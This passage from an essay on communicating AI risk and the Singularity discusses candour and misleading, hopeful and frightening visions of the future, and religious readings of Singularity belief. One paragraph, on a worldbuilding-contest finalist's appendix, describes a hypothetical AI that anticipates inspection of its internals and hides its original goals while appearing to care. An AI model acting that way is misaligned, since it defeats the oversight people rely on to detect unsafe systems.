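In the early 2020s Yudkowsky said publicly that he did not expect researchers to learn how to control superintelligence in time, and MIRI began to shift from research to warning the world. In March 2023 he argued in *TIME* that an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems asked for too little. He wanted an indefinite worldwide halt and said countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

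Yudkowsky meant airstrikes as a way to enforce an international agreement, but many critics repeated the airstrike proposal without mentioning the agreement. When a reporter at a White House briefing raised his prediction that everyone would die, people laughed. Yudkowsky had warned writers in 2000 about being quoted this way, but he now evidently thought stating his conclusion was worth the risk.

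In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023), Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture demanded candour from others. They said they had met too many people in AI safety, business and politics who kept quiet about wanting progress towards human-level AI to stop. These people think it won't stop, so they ask for something more feasible and don't mention a halt, hoping that listeners will take the smaller request seriously. Leahy and Alfour called this lying, even without outright falsehoods, because the speakers hide their beliefs in a way that predictably leaves others believing something false.

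They also thought that holding back one's real view was bad strategy. If a hundred experts privately want a halt but publicly ask for safety tests, each sees ninety-nine colleagues asking for tests and concludes that a halt has no support. An official who consults them will conclude the same. Their caution helps make a halt infeasible, and any one of them could weaken this effect by speaking up. The argument assumes only that people can't coordinate on a view nobody admits to holding, not that the public will like that view. It doesn't apply to experts who prefer tests to a halt, and outsiders can't easily tell which experts those are.

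MIRI adopted candour as policy the next year. In *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, its communications manager, Gretta Duleba, said that the aim was to convince major powers to shut down the development of frontier AI systems worldwide. She gave three main reasons for not softening the message: bluntness suited the people at MIRI, audiences were tired of political performance and knew when somebody was manipulating them, and a milder message could not produce such a drastic policy. The last reason is hard to dispute, because an official who hears only that AI needs better testing has no reason to negotiate a treaty to halt its development, however much that official trusts the speaker.

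In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), MIRI's president, Nate Soares, argued that listeners take their cue from the speaker's manner. If an expert mentions extinction with visible embarrassment, listeners treat it as an embarrassing thing to believe. They are more likely to see it as a sensible worry if the expert treats it as one, shared by many respected scientists. Part of his evidence was that advance copies of his book with Yudkowsky drew praise from people in national security and government whom he had not expected to win over.

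That experience is some evidence for Soares's advice, because many advisers had assumed that such people would recoil. But authors choose whom to approach, and people who recoil don't write endorsements. The advice may also work better for a well-known scientist, whose calm confidence listeners may read as competence, than for a stranger, who may come across as a crank.

In practice, the campaign for a halt doesn't tell the public everything its members believe. MIRI speaks bluntly about extinction but says far less about uploaded minds, the end of ageing or the settlement of other galaxies, which Yudkowsky once discussed at length. This needn't be dishonest. People deciding whether to support a halt need to know that the campaigners expect everyone to die without one, but not what they think about uploading. "Say everything" therefore means something closer to "say whatever your recommendation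 depends on", which also takes less time.

### How people received the book

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025, became a *New York Times* bestseller. Its central claim is that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods and understanding, it will kill everyone. Reviewers were divided. David Shariatmadari, in *The Guardian*, found the book clear but its conclusions hard to accept. Adam Becker's review in *The Atlantic* was headlined "The Useful Idiots of AI Doomsaying".

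Some former officials took the book seriously. Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, recommended it as a clear and compelling account of the risk. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had led the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, doubted that AI was on course to cause human extinction. But he allowed that this might be a failure of imagination on his part, and thought the book's proposals deserved serious consideration. According to multifoliaterose, a listener who finds the main claim incredible can be expected to turn against the whole subject. Shanahan did not, at least in print. However, he is only one reader, and his comments appeared in a blurb, which the publisher would probably not have printed if he had rejected the subject.

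Several of the sharper objections came from people who already worried about AI. William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism, had hoped for a case that took account of recent machine learning and of criticism of the authors' older arguments, and said he did not get one. Clara Collier, in a review for the magazine *Asterisk*, complained that the book relied on a sudden leap in machine intelligence without properly defending that assumption. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, enjoyed most of the book and shared much of the authors' concern, but did not think the book justified its near-certainty. All three thought the authors were too confident, but none wanted them to pretend to hold a milder view.

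Blunt speakers can also seem to speak for people who disagree with them. When LessWrong redesigned its front page to promote the book, Neyman took part in a dispute, in *Eric Neyman's Shortform*, over whether this went too far. One of the site's designers conceded that the promotion was much more intense than earlier banners, and said this was mostly because the team had found a design it liked. The objection was that the earlier banners had mostly advertised events and material that would interest people because they used the site, whereas this one advertised a book with a thesis. Many people who work on AI safety use LessWrong and reject that thesis, but a newcomer could reasonably have concluded from the page that the site's users shared it.

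The book showed that a large publisher, a broad readership and some senior figures will tolerate the claim at its bluntest. Sales figures don't measure how many people saw the title and decided the subject was silly. A year later, the Sanders bill proposed something close to what the book advocates, but by then AI agents had attacked a real company and several heads of AI laboratories had issued their own warnings, so nobody can say how much the book contributed.

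### Lying, misleading and withholding

Leahy and Alfour used one word for several kinds of conduct that philosophers usually distinguish. A person *lies* by asserting something they believe is false to make someone else believe it. A person *misleads* by saying only true things that they expect to produce a false belief. A person *withholds* by not mentioning something, which may merely leave the listener uninformed.

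Suppose a legislator asks an adviser whether mandatory safety tests would be enough to make advanced AI safe, and the adviser privately thinks that only a worldwide halt would be enough. Answering yes would be a lie. If the adviser calls tests "a vital step" and changes the subject, every word may be sincere, but the legislator will leave thinking that tests are most of the answer. If the legislator had asked only how such tests work, an adviser who explained them without mentioning the halt would have withheld an opinion that nobody requested.

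Most people would blame the second adviser nearly as much as the first, and many would not blame the third at all. The third case changes if the legislator relies on the adviser for general guidance, since silence then suggests that there is nothing more to say. Under a rule of revealing things only when asked, the people who most need the information often won't get it, because they don't know to ask. Yudkowsky's invariance test deals with the same cases from the listener's side.

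Leahy and Alfour were therefore right about much of the conduct they described, but the word "liar" weakens their case. A careful speaker who has never asserted a falsehood will deny being a liar, and the argument then becomes one about the word. The charge of misleading people is harder to dismiss. Effective altruists had already quarrelled in a similar way over an essay called *EA Has a Lying Problem*. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum said that its author, Sarah, was taking an ethical position as well as a practical one. As the commenter read her, she held that such conduct was never acceptable and that its disrespect for the public was enough to condemn it. Somebody who holds this view would object to misleading the public even if it worked.

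### Caveats and scary scenarios

Climate scientists faced the same problem earlier. In a 1989 interview with *Discover*, the climatologist Stephen Schneider called it a "double ethical bind". He and his colleagues had promised as scientists to tell the whole truth, with all its doubts and caveats, but as human beings they also wanted to reduce the danger of climate change, which required public support and therefore media coverage. That pushed them towards scary scenarios, simple dramatic statements and little mention of doubt. He said that no formula could settle the matter and that each scientist had to find the right balance "between being effective and being honest", adding, "I hope that means being both."

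For years, opponents quoted the passage without its last sentence as proof that climate scientists approved of exaggeration. They used Schneider's admission of a temptation as evidence that he had given in to it. He later recommended metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty, backed by longer articles and books for people who wanted the detail. This resembles Yudkowsky's first-step and second-step documents, except that Schneider wanted the short version to include the doubts too.

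People who advocate saying everything one believes usually have a frightening belief in mind, but the whole truth also includes the reasons that belief might be wrong. A six-word title can state the belief but is too short to include the doubts, so a speaker can be sincere in a headline and still tell the public only half of what Schneider thought scientists owed it.

In *Epistemic Trust and the Ethics of Science Communication* (2018), the philosopher Stephen John went further and argued against transparency, openness, sincerity and honesty as general rules for scientists who address the public. He reasoned that laypeople can't check the evidence themselves, so to learn from experts they need to believe that scientists announce a claim only when it has met the standards of their field, and that a claim which meets those standards is good enough for laypeople to accept too.

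Many people also have a false picture of how science works. They may imagine that real scientists never disagree about how to present data or make judgement calls. If they see ordinary practice in full, it will look corrupt to them, and they may reject a well-supported conclusion. John's main example was the theft of emails from climate researchers at the University of East Anglia in 2009. In one email a researcher mentioned a "trick" for presenting temperature data. He meant a neat technique, but many readers took it as a confession of fraud, so the extra information left them with a less accurate view than before. Later inquiries cleared the researchers of fabricating their results, though some criticised them for not being open enough.

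John's objection to sincerity bears more directly on the Singularity. If laypeople rely on the standards of a field, they need experts to report what has met those standards, not their private convictions, which can mislead people who mistake them for findings. When a researcher says that superintelligence will almost certainly kill everyone, a listener may take this as the established view in computer science. But in the largest survey of AI researchers, which Katja Grace and colleagues published in 2024, the median respondent put the chance of extinction or a similarly permanent disaster at 5 per cent, which is shocking but far from certainty.

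Speakers can adopt the remedy without hiding any of their beliefs. In about ten seconds, a speaker can say, "I think this is very likely, most of my colleagues think it is less likely, and here is why I disagree with them."

John's argument also supports secrecy less strongly here than in climate science. It works best where a field has standards that deserve the public's trust, so that people are better off believing its conclusions than inspecting its workings. Forecasting about superintelligence has no such standards. Researchers disagree about what would count as evidence, and many work for companies that sell AI. An expert who conceals the workings in this field may only be preventing the public from fairly judging how uncertain everyone is.

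### Exposed secrets and sincere mistakes

Candour works best when the alternative is a secret that later comes out. In 2016 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote to his colleagues that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI. He said the "Open" in the company's name meant that everyone should benefit from AI, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He thought sharing everything was the right strategy for recruitment for the time being. OpenAI published the email in 2024, during a dispute with Elon Musk. There are respectable safety reasons for not publishing the design of a dangerous machine, and Sutskever could have given them publicly in 2016. Because the email came out eight years later instead, it made the company's early openness look like a way to recruit.

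A commenter on LessWrong described a brother who had decided not to worry about AI risk because Yudkowsky struck him as cultish. The brother's main examples were two things Yudkowsky had kept secret. Yudkowsky had deleted a post by a user called Roko, who speculated that a future AI might punish people who failed to help create it. He had also refused to publish the transcripts of experiments in which he played an AI and talked people into letting it out of confinement. The brother already knew that Yudkowsky predicted catastrophe. He objected partly because the ideas were strange and partly because somebody seemed to be hiding something.

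Candour protects listeners much less against honest error. A listener who knows that a speaker is sincere knows what the speaker believes, but not whether it is true. Sincerity may even make a mistake more persuasive, since people are less sceptical when they can tell that nobody is trying to manipulate them.

In 2000, Yudkowsky believed in his plan as sincerely as he believes in his current views. If he had argued for it to the whole world as bluntly as he argues now, and the world had believed him, he would have won support for a project that he now expects to kill everyone. But a public argument might also have brought him critics who could have changed his mind sooner.

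## The case for describing a good future, and the case for leaving it blank

Campaigners for a halt to AI have to tell the public what they fear, but they don't need to say much about what they hope for. Those who want advanced AI have a harder choice, because people will eventually ask them what it is for. Some answer in great detail, while others think a detailed answer does more harm than silence because it will sound absurd, frightening, or like an advertisement.

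### Why describe it at all

One argument for describing a good future is that people rarely support a big change they can't picture. If a speaker says only that the world will change beyond recognition, listeners will fill in the rest mostly from films. Ayesha and Parag Khanna, who write about technology and society, made this argument on the website Big Think in 2010. They complained that futurists explained the science but rarely told ordinary people what it would mean for them, leaving film-makers and novelists to do so in works such as *Blade Runner* and the *Terminator* series.

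The Khannas recommended advice that Robert Tercek, who had worked with Oprah Winfrey, gave at a futurist conference at Harvard. Tercek told speakers to be honest about the challenges, talk about today as well as the future, and appeal to emotional instinct over intellect. He also told them "No Jargon, No Freaks, No Weirdness", which would exclude most of what believers in the Singularity like to talk about.

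Another argument for describing a good future is that people make worse decisions when they consider only what could go wrong. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, made this argument in *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly* (2021). Someone who finds the idea of a wonderful future silly will see less reason to prevent a catastrophe that would rule it out. Karnofsky looked for a field that studied where society should be heading in the long run and found only a branch of literary criticism. When he asked people at its annual conference why they had come, a common answer was that it was close by. He noted that social scientists have a large literature on how to run auctions, and thought they could surely manage a few dozen papers on society's long-run direction.

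*Positive visions for AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that dwelling on catastrophe might help to cause it. Its main example is Altman, who has said that Yudkowsky got him interested in the subject. But Yudkowsky promoted superintelligence for years before he warned against it, so the example doesn't show that a more hopeful message would have been safer.

The best argument for describing a good future is political, because a society can't choose a goal that nobody states. If the people building AI have a goal and keep it to themselves, nobody else can object until it is too late, which is roughly what Yudkowsky hoped for in 2000. This argument holds even if the description is unattractive. If a company says that it wants people to merge with machines and the public is appalled, the company has advertised itself badly, but people have learned something they needed to know.

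### Kurzweil's picture

Kurzweil has given the public its best-known picture of life after the Singularity. In *The Singularity Is Near*, people merge with their machines until most of their intelligence is no longer biological. Poverty and disease disappear, and people live for as long as they want. Eventually this combined civilisation begins to change the structure of the universe. The sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), keeps the same predicted dates and includes a long chapter of evidence that life has already been improving, with charts of measures such as literacy and poverty. Readers therefore see a trend they can check before Kurzweil asks them to extend it into the future.

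Kurzweil makes the promise more intimate in person. The science writer Adam Becker collects examples in *More Everything Forever* (2025), a book critical of visions like his. Kurzweil has said that people will be funnier, sexier and better at music. He answered "Absolutely" when somebody at the 2024 South by Southwest festival asked whether anyone in the audience would live for five hundred years.

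Kurzweil also expects to talk to his father again. His father died of a heart attack in 1970, when Kurzweil was 22, and Kurzweil has kept fifty boxes of his letters, music and bills. He expects a future AI to combine these with DNA from around the grave and the memories of people who knew his father. Tiny robots would collect those memories from their brains. The result would be a program that talks and responds as his father did. Kurzweil accepts that one could argue the program would not be his father, but he thinks he could make a strong case that it would be more like his father than the man himself would be if he had lived.

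Anyone who has lost a parent can see why Kurzweil wants this, and a chart of computer speeds doesn't have the same effect. But a listener is also likely to remember the robots at the grave. Becker opens his chapter on the Singularity with the story, so many readers will have made up their minds before he explains any of Kurzweil's reasoning.

Some readers accept the goal but reject the forecast. In *The Singularity Is Far* (2008), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson found Kurzweil a humane idealist and said he would hesitate for about five seconds before pressing a button to end loneliness, disease and death. But he didn't believe any of it would happen by 2045.

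Aaronson also objected to detailed pictures of the future because the more distant a goal is, the more likely people are to discover on the way that it was the wrong one. He couldn't say what might make uploading look foolish, but he asked whether anyone could name a pre-1950 forecast about the 21st century that doesn't now seem mostly quaint. He guessed at the time that human-level AI would take many centuries or even millennia, and that guess has aged much worse than his point about goals. If the goal is close, people will have less time to find out whether they were wrong to want it.

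### Altman's lakes and Bostrom's solved world

Altman's method in *The Gentle Singularity* is almost the reverse of Kurzweil's. He begins his account of the 2030s by saying that people will still love their families, play games and "swim in lakes". In the next paragraph he says the decade will probably be wildly different from any earlier time. He then discusses robots that build other robots, the possible start of space colonisation, and brain-computer interfaces that would let some people "plug in". His predictions are nearly as radical as Kurzweil's, but he delivers them calmly and moves on quickly.

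Altman expects whole classes of jobs to disappear, and he says that nobody has yet solved the problem of making AI systems do what people really want. But in the sentence about jobs he adds that the world will be getting richer so quickly that new policies will become possible. The reviewer at Ars Technica thought the central thesis was that AI is all upside, which is an unfair summary of the text but a reasonable account of the impression it leaves.

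In his most interesting argument, Altman imagines a subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago who looks at modern office work and concludes that we have fake jobs and are playing games to amuse ourselves. He hopes we would think the same about jobs in the distant future, and is sure the people doing them will find them important and satisfying. This may well be true, but the farmer never had to change jobs himself, because the shift happened over many generations of his descendants. Somebody who loses their work in the 2030s would be more like the farmer than the descendants, so the comparison offers them very little.

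The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who became famous for writing about the dangers of superintelligence, devotes *Deep Utopia* (2024) to this problem. He assumes that everything has gone well and that technology can do whatever is physically possible, then asks what people would do all day. Losing paid work is the easier problem, since people could take up hobbies or spend more time with their children. But if a machine could make you fit without exercise, teach you a language without study and look after your children better than you can, many free-time activities would lose their point too.

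Bostrom thinks that people could still have pleasure, rich experiences and purposes they set for themselves, as players do in a game. He presents this as a week of imaginary lectures, with questions from students, and leaves much unresolved. This is an honest way to describe a good future, but it makes poor publicity because it introduces many readers to a worry they had never had, that they would be useless in such a future.

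### A contest for hopeful futures

When company heads and famous authors describe the future, they have a large say in what counts as a good one. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, tried to involve more people by running a worldbuilding contest in 2022 with $100,000 in prizes. Entrants had to write a detailed and plausible history of a future in which researchers had worked out how to make advanced AI safe before 2045. They also wrote short stories about a day in the life of people living in that future.

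One finalist's story centers on a way to get governments to take the danger seriously. Researchers learn to read an AI's internal representation of the world and use this to find out what the AI expects to happen. For example, they ask whether anything like humans would still exist in a hundred years if they gave the AI unmonitored access to the internet. If its predictions are disturbing, the researchers take them to world leaders, who then have no excuse for continuing to race.

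The finalist also published a long appendix on a forum for effective altruists. It contained doubts and grim possibilities that he had thought irresponsible to raise in a work for the general public. He worried most that an AI expecting this kind of inspection might prepare for it. Most of its mind could sincerely believe that it cared about people, while a small hidden part kept its original goals and waited. He wrote that he didn't know how to prevent this. He had also noticed that his entry seemed to present the method as a reliable test of whether an AI was safe, and the organisers let him correct that.

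Much of this is to his credit, since he published his doubts under the same name and invited people to read them. The rules also required a story in which things had worked out. But his doubts were about the step that produces the happy ending, and someone who read only the story would not have learned that its author could not say how to make the central idea work. He could have given this worry to one of his characters in a paragraph, which might have improved the story.

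### A better future would be frightening

The most radical argument for not describing a good future is that an accurate description would horrify us. Yudkowsky made this argument in *Eutopia is Scary* (2009), using "eutopia" to mean a future that really is good, rather than the reassuring kind found in books.

Yudkowsky thought that the future would make us uncomfortable because it was better, not because it had a hidden flaw. He imagined bringing Benjamin Franklin to the early 21st century. Franklin was clever and forward-looking, and would probably agree that life had improved, but Yudkowsky thought he would still be amazed, disgusted and frightened. People today react the same way to the past. In films from around 1950, a man may slap a woman without anyone objecting, and some people in the 16th century set fire to cats for entertainment. If moral standards keep improving, something we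 consider normal will look just as bad to our descendants, and some of what they consider normal will shock us.

Yudkowsky thought this explained why fictional utopias are so dull. Their authors want to show how well their political ideas would work, so they make everything comfortable and safe. As an experiment, he tried to invent a better world in which he would feel out of place, adding any arguably good idea that offended him. For example, this world had abolished textbooks, and people considered it rude to discuss science in public, for the same reason that it is rude to reveal the end of a film. This appalled him because he loved the idea of science as public knowledge.

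To his surprise, he found the result more attractive than any of his serious proposals. He realised he had designed those to look sober and sane, with everything voluntary and nothing that would upset people. He also found the new world so seductive that he had to try not to get lost in it, and he concluded that imagining one's ideal future in too much detail might be unwise. He never published more than a glimpse of the setting.

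If he is right, an accurate description of a good future will repel people, and a description they find comfortable is probably inaccurate.

However, Yudkowsky himself said that being shocking doesn't make a future good, and that the vast majority of possible changes are for the worse. A reader of his *31 Laws of Fun* (2009) asked how anybody could know that the world had improved since Franklin's time. Perhaps Franklin would be horrified because some of what he saw was horrifying. In *[SEQ RERUN] Eutopia is Scary*, a later discussion of the essay, another reader pointed out that a freezing European peasant from the year 1000 would also have found much to enjoy in the public baths of ancient Rome, a thousand years earlier. The peasant would presumably have been shocked by the Romans' many gods too. That shock would show only that the two societies were different, not which was better. If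 a speaker answers every objection by saying that a good future was bound to upset people, no objection can count against the future they describe.

In *31 Laws of Fun*, Yudkowsky still offers advice to people who want to describe the future. He tells them to picture a typical day for someone who has lived in the new world for a while, rather than the moment when that person first hears the good news. A poor and exhausted peasant would be delighted to hear that he need never work again and that the streets are paved with gold, but two months later he might be bored. The hopeful essays also helped some readers. One wrote under *Eutopia is Scary* that the series had made them much happier, because they had assumed that everyone would die in some apocalypse.

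### Why utopias sound unpleasant

Karnofsky tested how people react to descriptions of utopia. He collected the most appealing ones he could find, wrote some of his own and asked several hundred people to rate them out of five. None averaged as high as four. The highest-rated was a world of freedom and plenty in which people could do as they liked so long as they didn't interfere with anyone else. This surprised him, since most respondents were on the political left. A utopia he had written around the government did terribly.

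He thought utopias tend to sound *dull*, *homogeneous* and *alien*. They sound dull because people get much of their satisfaction, and many of their friendships, from dealing with problems. They sound homogeneous because an author has to describe some particular way of life, which then seems to apply to everyone. They sound alien because people value many things about their present lives that they couldn't easily list, so they feel that something is missing from the utopia.

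His main example was *Walden Two*, B. F. Skinner's novel about a planned community. Its members work four hours a day and spend the rest of their time on things like music, chess and tennis. Each detail sounds like an improvement, but Karnofsky pictured fake smiles and a vague pressure not to complain. The community seemed worse as he read on and learned that it raises its children together and discourages people from saying thank you.

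An author can avoid much of this by promising only freedom and choice, and letting readers fill in the rest. But readers can't picture freedom and choice in general, so the promise doesn't move them. An author who adds detail to make it vivid brings back the original problems.

In a follow-up, *Visualizing Utopia* (2021), Karnofsky offered a range of futures. They run from a world identical to ours but without cancer to one where everybody feels the greatest possible pleasure all the time, which he expected most people to hate. In between is a world where nobody has to work to survive and artists have become far more ambitious. One of their "songs" is a simulation in which the listener lives through fifty years of somebody else's life, including a long marriage and a painful divorce, then walks into a bar and hears a band playing exactly the right tune. He hoped most readers would like some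 point on the range, even if they disagreed about which.

He also reported that single features of a utopia scored much higher than whole utopias. "No one goes hungry", "there is no violent conflict" and "there is no discrimination by race or gender" all scored at least 4.5. This was one informal survey, and people who like the idea of ending hunger may not like the technology that a speaker says will end it. But the gap fits his explanation, because someone who hears that nobody will go hungry can imagine the rest of their life staying the same.

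That also makes it easy to mislead people. Karnofsky offered the world without cancer as one end of a range, and never claimed to expect it. If a speaker who does expect a Singularity tells the public that life will be much the same, only without cancer, they are describing a future they don't believe in. This fails Yudkowsky's invariance test for the same reason the story about the modest helpers did.

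### How Amodei chose what to describe

In October 2024 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published a long essay about how AI could improve the world, called *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He began by explaining why he had previously said so little on the subject:

- *Leverage.* He thought that market forces would produce many of the benefits anyway, while people's choices could make a big difference to the risks.
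- *Propaganda.* When an AI company talks about the wonders of AI, it can seem to be distracting people from the dangers. He also thought it was bad for the soul to spend too long promoting one's own business.
- *Grandiosity.* He disliked it when leaders talked as though they were prophets who would bring about the new world single-handed.
- *Science fiction.* Talk of uploaded minds and space travel makes the claims feel unreal. It also brings in unstated assumptions about what sort of future is desirable, so that the result reads like a fantasy for a small subculture.

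The worry about propaganda applies mostly to people who sell AI. Grandiosity and a science-fiction tone are problems of style that a careful writer can avoid. Only the point about leverage gives everyone a reason to concentrate on the risks, but people's choices also affect who gets the benefits, which weakens the argument. Amodei wrote the essay anyway because he thought people needed hope as well as fear.

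He then limited his description to the five to ten years after "powerful AI" arrives. He used that term because he thought "artificial general intelligence" had gathered too much hype. He rejected the idea that powerful AI would transform the world within days, because cells grow at their own speed and clinical trials take time. In medicine, he mainly predicted that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress into those five to ten years. This is a huge claim, but readers can think about it by asking what human scientists might have achieved by 2100 without AI.

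On that basis Amodei predicted the end of most cancer, the prevention of Alzheimer's disease, cures for most mental illness and a human lifespan of about 150 years. He told readers he was leaving out mind uploading because he thought it was almost certainly possible in principle but unlikely within his ten years. Because he disclosed this, readers have no reason to feel deceived by the omission. In a footnote he predicted that some people would find his vision tame, and replied that "tame is good from a societal perspective" because people can handle only so much change at once.

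The essay is much less specific about work. Amodei thought people would keep their economic value for a while, but that the present economic system would eventually stop making sense. He mentioned a universal basic income as one possible part of the answer, along with some stranger ideas, and said the section was short because he didn't have clear answers. That is honest, but many people would first ask how they will pay the rent, and his account of that is vague while his account of the end of cancer is detailed.

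The essay also describes what happens if everything goes right. In January 2026, Amodei returned to what could go wrong in a 38-page sequel, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported on before its release. He wrote that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and that it was deeply unclear whether its institutions were mature enough to use it.

Amodei's timetable also creates a problem for Karnofsky's most reassuring argument. Karnofsky thought that much of the modern world would horrify a person from 300 years ago, but that somebody who had lived through all 300 years one step at a time might feel fine about it. People could try things out, drop what didn't work and get used to the rest. If AI fits most of a century of change into a decade, they will have far less time to adjust. Amodei himself thought his pace was close to the limit of what society could absorb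 without extreme turbulence. A forecast of rapid change is therefore a reason to describe the future earlier, even if it also makes the description more alarming.

### One hope in three versions

A speaker who hopes that AI will lead to far less disease could express this hope as a claim about medicine, lifespan or uploaded minds.

*"AI could help doctors cure most cancers within fifteen years."* This appeals to people because nearly every family has some experience of cancer, and hardly anybody will object to the goal. The evidence is also of a familiar kind. Death rates from cancer have been falling by about 2 per cent a year for decades, as Amodei notes, and trials can show whether a new drug works. But listeners would learn little from it about superintelligence. Amodei complained that people often imagine AI as a tool for analysing data, when he means something that would do nearly all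 the work of a biologist. A listener could also reasonably ask whether a narrower and safer kind of AI would be enough.

*"AI could slow ageing so much that people live to 150."* This offers something to healthy people too, including extra decades with their families, but it needs much more evidence. Amodei points out that life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75 in the 20th century, so another doubling would continue the trend. But he concedes that the earlier gains came mostly from preventing early deaths, especially among children, which raises the average without extending old age. His better evidence is that some drugs extend the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50 per cent, although a rat experiment takes a few years and a human one could take a lifetime.

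More people will dislike a future that promises much longer lives than one that promises a cure for cancer, even though the first promises them more. In a 2013 Pew Research Center survey, 56 per cent of American adults said they would not want treatments that let them live to at least 120. Some people worry about boredom or about rulers who never die, and others have religious reasons for accepting death, but these objections don't apply to a cure for cancer.

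*"People could copy their minds into computers, where no disease could reach them."* For a few listeners, this is by far the most exciting version. Kurzweil compares a person to software with no backup, and death to the loss of the only copy. But the speaker now needs evidence that a machine could record a brain in enough detail, that a computer could run the result, and that the copy would be conscious. Even then, no trial could show whether the patient had survived, because an accurate copy would say it had survived whether or not the patient had. Many people who want to be rid of cancer also want to keep their bodies.

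A speaker who believes all three claims doesn't have to give them equal weight. They could present the cancer claim with its evidence, say that research on ageing might go much further, and mention that they are leaving out some stranger, more uncertain possibilities. This is close to what Amodei did. The same approach would be less honest from someone whose main reason for wanting superintelligence is to live for ever as an uploaded mind. If that person talks only about cancer, listeners will learn about a real benefit but not about what the speaker is trying to build.

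## The case that Singularity talk is itself hype or religion

Some critics think the idea of the Singularity is itself flawed, and that a tamer version, which offers people a cure for cancer instead of an uploaded mind, only makes the flaw harder to see. They variously call the idea a religion, a distraction from politics, a sales pitch and a bad forecast. These charges need different evidence, and AI progress in 2025 and 2026 has weakened some of them much more than others.

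### The rapture of the geeks

In Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick*, the science journalist John Horgan called the Singularity a cult and repeated its nickname, "rapture of the geeks". A long newspaper article about Kurzweil had annoyed him by implying that people should take the idea seriously because clever, successful people believed in it. Horgan replied that he also knew clever Catholics and Buddhists, and that their faith didn't make resurrection or reincarnation more credible. He was right, and his point applies both to speakers who cite respected names to avoid being dismissed and to critics who cite clever sceptics.

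Horgan also objected on scientific grounds. Kurzweil had argued that the brain must be simpler than it looks, because the compressed genome that contains its design takes up only about 50 million bytes. Horgan answered that neuroscientists and geneticists kept finding new layers of complexity, and that decoding the human genome had so far done little for medicine. He may still be right about the brain, but his objection counts against one of Kurzweil's routes to smarter machines, which was to work out how the brain thinks first. Engineers instead built today's AI systems by training large networks on text and other data.

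The computer scientist Nick Szabo, who designed a forerunner of Bitcoin, also thought the Singularity was basically a religious idea, and a useful one for selling AI research to investors. He pointed out that growth which looks exponential eventually levels off, because physics limits how much information anyone can process. He also said that an unpredictable future was nothing new, since nobody can predict the stock market either. He doubted that general intelligence existed, and expected specialised machines to easily outcompete a general one in the marketplace. He thought that even a store of knowledge like Wikipedia would be almost meaningless to a computer.

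The last prediction has failed. General-purpose language models learn from text that includes Wikipedia, and they now translate, write programs and solve mathematical problems that once seemed to need separate machines. Szabo's point about growth levelling off still holds, but nobody can tell from it when that will happen. One reader replied that the physical limits were so far above existing computers that growth could continue for many more doublings.

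All of these objections can be made without calling Singularity talk a religion. They are claims about brains, physics and markets, so later events could support some of them and refute others.

### Geraci's apocalyptic AI

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, made the comparison much more carefully. Geraci (2008), in *Apocalyptic AI*, compared popular books on robotics and AI with early Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. He concentrated on Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec, who wrote about copying minds into machines before Kurzweil made the idea famous. Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, worked out the parallels in more detail:

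- *A corrupt present.* In the ancient texts, evil rules the world and good people suffer. For Moravec and Kurzweil the enemy is the body, which learns slowly, forgets quickly and then dies. Moravec considered the waste of knowledge and function the worst thing about a person's death.
- *A coming break.* The ancient writers expected God to defeat evil soon, as part of a fixed plan. Moravec and Kurzweil expect evolution and technology to defeat the limits of the body soon, and they consider this progress inevitable.
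- *New bodies.* Early Christians expected to receive glorified bodies, free from sin. Uploaded people would live in robots at first and later as software, and they would recreate the dead as simulations.
- *A heavenly world.* God's purified kingdom becomes a world of computation that spreads through space. Moravec called this a "Mind Fire", and Kurzweil described the universe as waking up.

*Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* (Geraci and Robinson, 2019) describes the belief that Jesus will reign on Earth for a thousand years before the Earth is finally destroyed. Apocalyptic AI follows a similar sequence, in which technology produces a paradise on Earth before machines replace biological life.

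Geraci thought the resemblance arose because these authors, though nearly all of them reject the Jewish and Christian God, grew up in a culture full of apocalyptic stories. He supported this with a comparison to Japan, where Shinto finds spiritual power in both natural and manufactured objects. When Japanese factories first installed industrial robots, they often held ceremonies with Shinto priests. The roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature. Since Japanese writers could fit robots into their religious traditions without promising an escape from the body, the technology alone doesn't explain why Western writers promised one. But Japan and the West differ in many other ways, so the comparison shows only that other stories were possible.

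Geraci wrote that the promises matter because they shape public discussion, whether or not they are plausible, and he credited these authors with honesty about their spiritual aims. Kurzweil has called his work a "spiritual quest" and written that people need a new religion. Geraci was not trying to refute anyone, so a critic who cites him to show that the Singularity won't happen is claiming more than he did.

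His account also fits some people better than others. It closely fits Kurzweil, with his plan to bring back his father. But Good's intelligence explosion requires no heaven or new bodies. Yudkowsky and Soares expect superintelligence to kill everyone, and don't promise that believers will survive. The anthropologist Beth Singler, whose essay Geraci and Robinson introduce, argues that the same anxiety lies behind both the hope and the despair. That may be true, but a theory that applies to predictions of both paradise and extinction also applies to almost any very large prediction, including well-supported warnings about nuclear war.

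### What the resemblance can show

A claim about the Singularity can sound religious and still be true. A commenter called Utilitarian made this point in a discussion under *The Superlative Summary* (2007), a blog post by a critic of transhumanism. He accepted that believers in the Singularity had some of the same motives as religious believers. But he said people also have similar motives for taking antibiotics and for taking homeopathic remedies, so "analysis of substance seems unavoidable".

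Another commenter, jimf, replied that the movement was a cult, so nobody inside it could analyse the substance impartially. He recalled a man on a Singularity mailing list who had blamed himself for almost destroying the world the previous Christmas by trying to program an AI, and said nobody on the list had seemed to find this strange. Utilitarian agreed that the chance of a lone amateur destroying the world this way was close to zero, but denied that the movement had an infallible leader. He named Kurzweil, Bostrom, Moravec and several others, and said they offered substantial criticism of one another's ideas.

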